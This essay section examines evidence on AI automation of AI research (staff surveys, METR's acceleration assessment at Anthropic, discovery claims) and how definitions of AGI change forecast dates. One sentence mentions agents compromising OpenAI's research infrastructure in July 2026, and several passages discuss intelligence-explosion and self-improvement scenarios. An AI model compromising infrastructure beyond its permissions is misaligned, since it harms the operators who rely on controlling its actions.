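
Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the usual benchmarks may not reflect how much work companies have automated in practice. One of the metrics they propose is capital's share of spending on AI R&D, which outsiders might prefer because it doesn't rely on anyone's rating of a task. If AI replaces researchers, a company should spend relatively more on computers and less on salaries. An accountant could check this share, but it would also rise if the company bought more chips for experiments that people had designed.

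### Faster tasks and faster research

AI has become much better at individual research tasks. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Researchers need this skill, but Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up the development of AI. Measuring that requires evidence from inside AI companies.

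Much of the evidence from inside AI companies comes from asking their staff. In October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimates came from informal Slack polls and interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company.

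METR has good reason to distrust such answers. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a randomised trial that METR ran in the spring of 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown doesn't show how AI affects programmers now. Their mistake is still relevant because they were judging their own everyday work and got even the direction of the effect wrong.

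Anthropic had already relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a substantial acceleration before AI R&D was fully automated. A company that tracks only whether AI can replace its researchers could miss such an acceleration.

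Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, it does not mean that research goes 12 times as fast. By the speed-up formula for partly automated work, making 55 per cent of a process 12 times as fast only doubles the speed of the whole. At Anthropic, the remaining work includes checking code. Claude now writes over 80 per cent of the code the company adopts, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint.

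Computing power is another limit. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had also grown a lot, so agents can't explain all of the increase. That month the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Computing power for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week, and experiments on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting to run. If computing power is that scarce, agents that propose experiments faster will mostly lengthen the queue, unless they also choose better experiments.

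Researchers at OpenAI appear to ask each other for technical help less often. Its research teams have held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but several teams have seen attendance decline in 2026, and one has stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help have also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel to which they have moved. This is only anecdotal evidence about the speed of research, but it describes people no longer needing help from other people, which productivity surveys don't capture.

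### What the extra work produces

OpenAI can easily count the code its research teams write, but it acknowledges that the count is hard to interpret because nobody knows how closely it follows research progress. Some of any extra code may be worthless, and a team that can build anything quickly may build things it would once have sensibly rejected.

OpenAI thinks the success rate of its agents could be a more useful measure, though harder to develop. But an agent can succeed at every task in a project that was a bad idea, so the results of whole projects matter too.

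Scientists could give a group of AI agents a research question that they have already answered but not yet published the answer to. The agents might write all the code, run the experiments and draft a paper. The scientists might then read the paper and reject it because the experiments are competent but don't answer the question.

This imaginary project would score very high on an automation index because AI did nearly everything between the question and the write-up, but it failed as research. A real trial with many questions would be more relevant to the progress definition than any productivity survey, if nobody stepped in to rescue the work. Scientists may be hard on a rival answer to their own question, so the judges should be other experts who don't know which papers came from AI. Even then, the trial wouldn't test how well AI chooses research questions.

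### Whether progress in AI has sped up

If AI were making AI research much more productive, AI should be improving faster. There were signs of this by September 2026, but they were open to dispute. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report on the model, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This didn't rule out a smaller effect, and in the same card Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

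Figures for the whole industry looked steadier. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is close to the trend since September 2024, which Epoch estimated at about 14 points a year. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam also interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

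Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch dates an earlier acceleration in the index to early 2024, well before AI could do much research. He considered an upward bend in benchmark results the clearest sign of a new acceleration, but he also looked at the price of renting chips. If algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips, each chip would become more useful and its rental price should rise. Todd thought prices might be rising in this way. With data up to about May 2026, he thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

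METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) is the first detailed outside examination of AI's part in research at a leading AI company. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal analyses. It also interviewed about 15 members of staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

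The models that Anthropic has released don't show this clearly. Zvi concedes that, from those alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. METR also had scores for three newer models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and has kept internal. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times speed-up in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes these newer models. The unreleased models also help explain why the public index looked steady in September. A second reason is that the index follows the best model from any company, whereas METR studied only Anthropic, which may have sped up while others did not.

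METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, so something else must explain the acceleration. Training compute did keep growing, and some of Anthropic's progress still came from it, as in earlier years.

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, but it is very unsure of the number and thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025. The table shows the pace that AI's contribution alone would have produced, assuming that the effects of the different causes add together. For example, if the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.72.

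| Overall pace, relative to March 2024 – October 2025 | Pace from AI's contribution alone, if AI caused half of the increase | If AI caused 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.24 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 times | 1.72 times |
| 3 times | 2 times | 2.6 times |

On METR's central figures, AI alone had still not doubled Anthropic's pace. This is narrowly consistent with the finding in the Opus 5.5 card, but a pace near the top of METR's range would contradict it. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Whether it has depends on the policy's wording as well as on the measurements.

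The report is stronger evidence than either company's own figures, and it found more acceleration than some well-informed people had predicted. According to Zvi, METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR lists several reasons its estimate could mislead. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the old rate was 10 points a year and the new one is 19, the ratio is 1.9, but if a normal year would have brought 13 points, the real ratio is about 1.5. The estimate could also understate acceleration in the near future, if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress again.

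Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and help other companies go faster.

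That reason is plausible, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. It also criticised its host, Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. The public version made AI's role look smaller than it was, which is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's other published figures. Anthropic has promised its own analysis of its pace of progress within weeks.

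CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *When AI Builds AI* that what the public knows about AI R&D automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. CSET considers the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting automation, and warns that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

A doubled pace also does not show that progress has become self-sustaining. A single ratio for the whole period since October 2025 can't distinguish a rate that is still rising from one that jumped once and then levelled off, and growth models allow for both. With λ at 0.7, multiplying research effort by 2.7 once would double the growth rate, which would then fall as the problems got harder. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12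 months, and it considers a faster acceleration a significant risk. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it is not confident in its current view.

The number of agents behind the doubling is a reason for some scepticism about an explosion. In August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If they were anything like full researchers, that many should have far more than doubled the pace. Many were probably doing small jobs, and others may have been duplicating work or waiting for experiments to finish. An optimist about AI could instead conclude that a great deal of capacity will be available when agents get better at choosing what to do.

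METR agrees with the companies about AI's share of research. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that these would soon play a larger role. McCandlish summarised METR's finding by saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic has therefore sped up its research a great deal but is still short of the progress threshold.

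### Discoveries outside AI research

The progress definition covers technology in general, so AI's record in other fields matters too. Mathematics is the most favourable case because it needs no laboratory. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. They include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one special class of objects.

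Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof removes nearly all doubt that the argument is valid, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. When there is no Lean proof, mathematicians have to check the argument themselves. OpenAI warns that the results it has not formalised could contain errors, and the Hodge proof did not follow the company's standard procedure. The 722 manuscripts may therefore contain considerably fewer than 722 correct and important theorems.

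Even if both of these proofs are right, they are better evidence of AI's speed than of its independence, because people had posed the questions, as with the cycle double cover conjecture. An AI that answers such questions faster than mathematicians can read the answers would transform mathematics. Mathematics would also be a good place to look for an AI that finds its own questions, because a failure there couldn't be blamed on a lack of laboratories.

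In biology it can be hard even to establish which part of a discovery was the AI's. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as *The New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

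"Helped to discover" can be true on either account. The dispute matters for the progress definition because "without human contributions" is a strict condition. If the decisive clue was in the Copenhagen group's findings, Claude made good use of human research, as a good colleague would, but the case is no evidence that it could have begun the research itself. Settling the dispute would require a record of everything Claude had been given before it proposed the system. Laboratories that want credit for autonomous discoveries will have to keep such records, as will scientists who want to protect the credit for their own work.

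### How to recognise the threshold

None of the figures so far, however high, would show that AI had crossed the progress threshold. Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research at AL4 while a person supervised every task, and Anthropic could do research ten times as fast as before while people still chose every direction. Decisive evidence would be research continuing just as well after people stop contributing to it.

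A company could test this by adapting METR's 2025 trial, which withdrew AI from randomly chosen tasks. The company would instead withdraw human guidance from randomly chosen research programmes. Both groups of programmes would start with the same models, code and supply of chips. People would set priorities, interpret results and suggest methods as usual in one group, while AI would do all of this in the other. If the group without human guidance made as much progress, the people in the other group would be adding nothing.

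Removing all supervision to take a measurement would be reckless, particularly after agents compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure in July 2026. People could still watch the unguided group and stop anything dangerous, as long as they offered no research ideas and recorded each veto. They could also keep maintaining the machines if the measurement counts only intellectual contributions. An AI would learn from vetoes which directions are off-limits, but it would learn much less than from a researcher's advice.

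The test would have to cover several generations of models, with each generation designing the next, so that the group couldn't succeed using only ideas that people had already had. The strongest sign would be that the group changed its method in a way no person had proposed, and then made progress that the old method could not have produced.

Signs that are easier to measure would probably come earlier. Anthropic could report how much work has reached AL5 in deciding what to research, where it matters most, and separately in writing code. OpenAI could publish what its researchers did when they intervened, and what happened on similar tasks when nobody did. If the only interventions left were corrections that did not change the result, the threshold would be close. If interventions became rarer but each one mattered more, people would be as necessary as before, and the falling intervention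 rate would be misleading.

Success in this test would establish the threshold only for AI research. The same comparison in a battery or drug laboratory would be slower and more expensive, because each generation of results depends on physical experiments. It would also be harder to fake, because one can directly measure whether a battery holds more charge than the last one.

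## How the definition changes forecast dates

Until somebody runs a test like that, dates for either threshold have to come from forecasts. A forecaster may expect human-level AI soon but AI that can advance technology without people much later.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI will arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2045, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. She expects AI to reach the progress threshold one, five or twenty years later, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and she thinks this lag is independent of when human-level AI arrives. This gives nine combinations of arrival date and lag. For example, the probability that human-level AI arrives in 2028 and AI reaches the progress threshold a year later, in 2029, is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

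| By the end of | Chance of human-level AI | Chance of reaching the progress threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 30% | 12% |
| 2035 | 70% | 37% |
| 2037 | 70% | 49% |
| 2046 | 100% | 61% |

Her chance of "AGI" by 2035 is therefore 70 per cent under one definition and 37 per cent under the other. Her median date, the first year by which the chance is at least 50 per cent, moves from 2032 to 2046.

The fourteen-year jump in the median occurs partly because the calculation uses only a few possible dates. The chance of reaching the progress threshold is 49 per cent in 2037 and stays there for nine years because no combination gives a date in between. If the probability rose steadily between the listed dates, the median would move from about 2030 to about 2038. The average date moves by 7.9 years, which is the average lag.

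The result also depends on the assumption that the lag is independent of when human-level AI arrives. If the technical advances that bring human-level AI early also shorten the lag, the early dates go with the one-year lag and the late date with the twenty-year lag. The chance by 2035 then rises only from 37 to 40 per cent, but the median falls from 2046 to 2037. Anyone who forecasts both thresholds should therefore say whether an unexpected date for one would change their forecast for the other.

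The lag could also be negative. If AI automates research in 2032 but can't handle every ordinary office job until 2037, it reaches the progress threshold five years before a strict version of human level. Many people seem to expect roughly this order. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey for Anthropic, found that 39 per cent of American adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5 per cent of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then. Anthropic's staff expect much faster progress but in the same order: 91 per cent expect the discovery, and just over half expect AI to be able to do most of their job.

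This is weak evidence about the lag, because an AI could make one great discovery with a lot of human help, and people may overestimate how hard their own jobs are to automate. The staff figure is more relevant, since much of the work at Anthropic is AI research. But an AI that does 80 per cent of a research job still leaves the rest to people, so it doesn't meet the progress definition.

### Surveys of AI researchers

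AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent answered, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

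The sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it was drawn from. The answers also date from December 2024, before GPT-5, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour is reached when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopts them. The table combines the 2024 results with those in Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

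| Year of survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance that all occupations can be automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

As a group, the respondents gave answers that are very hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of labour should then come no later than HLMI, but the respondents put it decades later. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asked about the 2023 results whether researchers really expect the world to leave such machines unused for several generations while AIs do the AI research. His question is about a delay in using the machines, but the gap is even harder to explain if full automation doesn't require anyone to use them.

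According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and framing may contribute. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of computers getting generally better, while "every occupation" makes them think of specific jobs, such as surgeon or plumber, and what could go wrong in each. If so, many who gave early dates for HLMI were not really thinking about every task.

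AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats the two questions as being about one event and merges the 2023 answers, which gives a 20 per cent chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This range is harder to remember than a single median year but summarises the answers more fairly. The surveys are a poor tool for measuring the lag between human-level AI and the progress threshold, because if changing "task" to "occupation" can move the date by 56 years, a gap of five or ten years between two other questions could easily come from the wording.

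In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which Grace and colleagues published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents also estimated the chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after HLMI. The median answers were 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. If the chance rises steadily in between, it reaches 50 per cent after about sixteen years.

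AI Impacts' definition of HLMI already includes research, so those sixteen years are the gap between automating research and making technology advance ten times as fast. The typical respondent apparently thought that machines could be better and cheaper than every human scientist for a decade or more before progress sped up that much. That is reasonable for someone who expects experiments or factories to be bottlenecks. On that view, a forecaster who uses "AGI" to mean very rapid progress would give a much later date than one who uses it to mean HLMI, even if they agreed about everything else.

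The same respondents were sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Half of them gave the argument for one no more than a 40 per cent chance of being broadly correct, and only 29 per cent gave it more than 60 per cent. Respondents could consistently expect an eventual tenfold speed-up and doubt an explosion, because a speed-up doesn't have to sustain itself. But these answers are ten years old, and researchers who have since worked with AI agents might answer differently.

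### Forecasts with stated criteria

Some forecasters work from explicit criteria, which makes it easier to see why their dates differ. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two questions about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", who have unusually good forecasting records. The Metaculus dates below come from its July 2026 list of questions. The panel's dates come from the institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

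| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, resolves ambiguous pronouns, does well at school-leaving mathematics and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, assembles a model car, and does well on tests of expert knowledge and programming | October 2032 |
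| Panel superforecasters | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Panel experts | The same | 2050 |

The earliest and latest dates are 22 years apart, and the criteria probably explain much of the difference. Today's systems can do most of what the weaker Metaculus question requires. The panel's question requires AI to beat very good professionals in every occupation of a certain kind, so a single occupation in which AI still falls short can delay the date by years.

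None of these questions requires AI to advance technology by itself. A system could pass every test in either Metaculus question without discovering anything. The panel's AI would have to outdo most scientists, since science is largely non-physical work, and enough copies of it might well meet the progress definition. The stronger Metaculus question also requires the AI to assemble a model car, which the progress definition does not, so an AI that could run a software laboratory without people could still fail it.

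The panel's dates, including its median of 2050, assume that AGI will arrive before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance. Someone who held both views would give AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80), so her median without the assumption would be later than 2050. Quoting 2050 on its own makes the experts sound more confident than they are.

The panel's question is also about whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, an earlier report from the Institute had presented some predictions about other panellists' answers as plain probabilities. After a commenter called titotal criticised this, the Institute changed the wording to state that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to say in 2030 that AI has progressed rapidly. An expert could be certain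 that progress will be slow and still expect 23 per cent of the panel to disagree. Similarly, an expert who expects AGI in 2040, but expects most of the panel to dispute it until 2045, would answer the panel's question with 2045.

Metaculus and the panel differ in both the questions asked and the people answering. Comparing the panel's answers to different questions is more informative, because the people stay roughly the same. The median expert expected AI to succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Their dates for AGI are 20 and 19 years later. The two groups differ by no more than three years on either question, so the choice of target changes the date far more than the choice between experts and superforecasters. The public differed more from both groups, with a median of 2037 for the eight-hour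 tasks.

The experts' forecasts about software tasks also seem inconsistent in a way that definitions don't explain. When the survey began in April 2026, the longest tasks at which AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time took people about an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the experts' forecast was 2030. Either they expected progress to slow down soon or they didn't compare their two answers. Superforecasters gave almost the same figure for 2026 but expected AI to reach eight hours two years sooner than the experts did, so they were probably more confident that the trend would continue.

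The Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. If the criteria stayed the same, this 37-year shift must have come from users changing their minds or different users joining, not from a change of definition. The forecast date itself is harder to interpret. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a forecasting website has to choose events that somebody can verify, and these tend to be narrower and easier than what most people mean by AGI.

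### Milestones in place of one date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, avoids asking for a single AGI date. It splits the path to superintelligence into a series of milestones:

- **Automated coder.** AI can do all the programming at a leading AI company.
- **Superhuman AI researcher.** AI can do the rest of AI research too, including the choice of what to try.
- **Top-human-expert-dominating AI.** AI is at least as good as the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.
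- **Superintelligence.** AI is far better than the best people at those tasks.

The superhuman AI researcher roughly corresponds to the progress definition, if one counts only AI research. The next milestone is a very demanding version of the human-level definition. This order is the reverse of the one in the worked example, because the AI automates its own field first and becomes good at everything else afterwards. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Abram Demski finds this order plausible because language models don't have to improve steadily at everything. If they keep improving at the skills that matter for an intelligence explosion, the other skills can catch up later.

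Separate milestones let people disagree about one step at a time. Two forecasters might both expect an automated coder in 2028. One thinks good judgement about research will come with a little more training, so she expects the superhuman researcher within months. The other thinks AI will need people to choose its research directions for another ten years. If they gave only a date for AGI, they would seem to disagree about AI in general, but their milestone dates show that they disagree about the step from writing code to choosing research. Evidence from inside AI companies bears directly on that step.

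Estimates of the gaps vary. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, puts about a year between superhuman coding and superintelligence. An earlier model by Tom Davidson, as described by Sarma and colleagues, covers a different stretch, from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can fully replace human researchers. Under a wide range of assumptions, that might take a few years instead of decades, because partial automation already speeds up the remaining work. This doesn't contradict the scenario, since Davidson's interval begins well before there is an automated coder.

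By November 2026 Kokotajlo thought the explosion would come in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Cotra thought some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The article notes that even most people worried about such risks expect the extreme ones to be a few years away. It also quotes a sceptic who complains that METR's report on Anthropic, the most influential new evidence, "is missing too much".

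Kokotajlo's date is for an intelligence explosion. Reporting it as "AGI in 2027" would suggest that he expects AI to match people in every kind of office job that year, which is a different claim. An explosion could start before AI has mastered much of that work. But it could also make AI better at that work very soon afterwards, so the two dates would be close together for someone who shares his view of how quickly one would follow the other.

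Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* forecasts separately when AI will be able to do most knowledge work and when it will actually be doing much of it. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and gives it an even chance of arriving by 2034. He gives the "diffusion gap", the time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs, a 25 per cent chance of lasting less than three years and a 50 per cent chance of lasting less than ten. If the length of the gap is independent of when AGI arrives, his numbers imply a chance of roughly 20 to 30 per cent that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work by 2037, although he thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to by then.

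Alexander's gap is about the use of AI, so it doesn't measure the lag to the progress threshold. He treats self-improvement as a reason AGI might come sooner, and calls its speed one of the biggest blank spots in his model. But his method would also work for the lag to the progress threshold, and it lets a reader who disagrees say which of his numbers is wrong.

### Comparisons that mix definitions

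In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and related terms, and warn that much apparent disagreement about dates comes from differences between them. They still put forecasts for different events side by side. They distinguish three stages: a capability exists, organisations use it, and it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

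Yet the review defines HLMI in two ways. In its summary, HLMI means machines that outperform people at every task, as in the AI Impacts surveys. In a later chapter, it means machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person, the definition used in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The review combines this easier standard with the AI Impacts dates and reports a gap of "more than 69 years" between HLMI and full automation of labour, although AI Impacts measured its gap using the stricter standard. This mix-up makes the gap look natural, since one would expect machines to manage most professions long before all of them. The gap is puzzling under the stricter definition, as Zvi complained.

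Sarma and colleagues also state that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. This doesn't explain the late date, because AI Impacts asked when occupations would become automatable rather than when they would be automated. The review therefore puts the answers in the wrong one of its three stages.

Language models wrote most of the review's prose, and Sarma and colleagues checked and revised it. They report that the drafts sometimes "conflated distinct concepts", which they tried to correct. There is no way to tell whether the review's two meanings of HLMI came from the models' drafts, and human writers often make the same mistake.

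Mixing definitions can also create the appearance of a trend that never happened. Müller and Bostrom found a median estimate of an even chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050. In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, the date was 2061. On a chart of "expert forecasts of HLMI", researchers would seem to have moved their forecasts back by more than a decade just as AI was starting to improve quickly. But the standard had risen from doing most professions as well as a typical person to doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The samples also differed, so we can infer almost nothing from the dates about whether opinion had shifted.

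Sarma and colleagues make a stronger case when they compare each method with its own earlier results. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Metaculus forecasts also moved earlier. This suggests that forecasters expect advanced AI sooner than they used to. But the sizes of the shifts aren't comparable, because a forecast of 2164 can move much further forward than one of 2060. The review also reports that asking the question in different ways changes the answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

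### Disagreements about words and about the world

Suppose two people accept every number in the worked example, but one uses the human-level definition of AGI and the other uses the progress definition. The first will put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 70 per cent, and the second will put it at 37 per cent. They disagree only about what "AGI" means. They expect the same future, so they couldn't find a bet on any actual event that both would want to take.

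Two people who forecast different dates for AGI may only be defining it differently. To check, one can drop the term "AGI" and ask both of them when AI will finish most eight-hour programming tasks, when an AI company will be able to send its researchers home without slowing down, and when AI will do half of all office work. If their answers match, they disagreed only about the definition. Otherwise, the first event on which their answers differ is a good place to start the argument.

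In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a small poll that asked 103 AI researchers about both AGI and self-improving AI, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. For AI that can repeatedly help to create a better version of itself with little human involvement, 26.2 per cent thought it already existed and another 21.4 per cent expected it within two years.

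The totals for the next two years are 46.6 and 47.6 per cent, a difference of one person. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the researchers expect no lag between the two events. But "little human involvement" is a weaker condition than no human involvement, and a volunteer sample of this size can't rule out a lag of a few years. The poll also doesn't show that researchers have brought their dates forward by more than a decade since the AI Impacts survey of 2024, because matching a well-trained person at a wide range of tasks is much easier than beating everyone at every task.

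Some disagreements would remain even if people agreed on a definition of AGI. For example, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. The company researchers may know things that outsiders don't, or they may overestimate their own work.

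The debate between Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is a clearer case because they discuss essentially the same target. According to Benson-Tilsen, Demski puts the probability of fast, unbounded, self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at about 50 per cent. Benson-Tilsen thinks confidence in AGI within ten years is unjustified. They agree that the language models of 2025 did badly on problems unlike anything in a textbook and needed far more data than people do to learn the same thing. They disagree about how much to infer from these weaknesses.

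Benson-Tilsen thinks that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have so far found only a few. If so, success at a growing number of familiar tasks is no reason to expect success at truly new ones. Demski replies that AI companies have changed their methods twice when the old ones were reaching their limits, first by training models on human feedback and then by training them to reason on problems with checkable answers. He also cites a research competition in which small design changes let models match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about as much text as a person learns from. This shows that the need for data can be reduced, but because GPT-2 was a weak model, it doesn't show that the same methods would work for an AI scientist. Since the debate, AI has produced new mathematical proofs, which weakens the examples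 of failure but doesn't settle whether AI can find its own problems.

Someone at a live debate between the two compared Demski's position to a game of whack-a-mole. Each time a critic names a weakness, Demski suggests a fix, but there may always be another weakness that nobody has thought of. Demski answers that researchers who fail can try again as often as they like. He adds that AI only needs to overcome the weaknesses that stand in the way of research before it can speed research up, and it could then help with the rest. This reply works much better for the progress definition than for the human-level one, because many weaknesses don't matter for automating research, while every remaining weakness delays the date when AI matches people at everything.

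The choice of definition can affect a factual dispute by changing which obstacles count. Choosing a definition still leaves a great deal of uncertainty. Demski says his own forecasts depend on whom he has talked to most recently. His median time to superintelligence is decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years after talking to Kokotajlo.

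## How contracts, company rules and laws draw the line

A forecaster can give a separate date for each definition of AGI, but a contract that stops payments when AGI arrives needs a single definition and somebody to apply it. So does a safety policy that holds back a model. Most of the contracts, company policies and laws that draw such a line base it on an amount of profit, a rate of progress or a quantity of computing power. Few depend on whether AI matches people across a broad range of work.

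### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a declaration of AGI could have cost Microsoft a lot of money. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, but its rights covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter gave the board wide discretion. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

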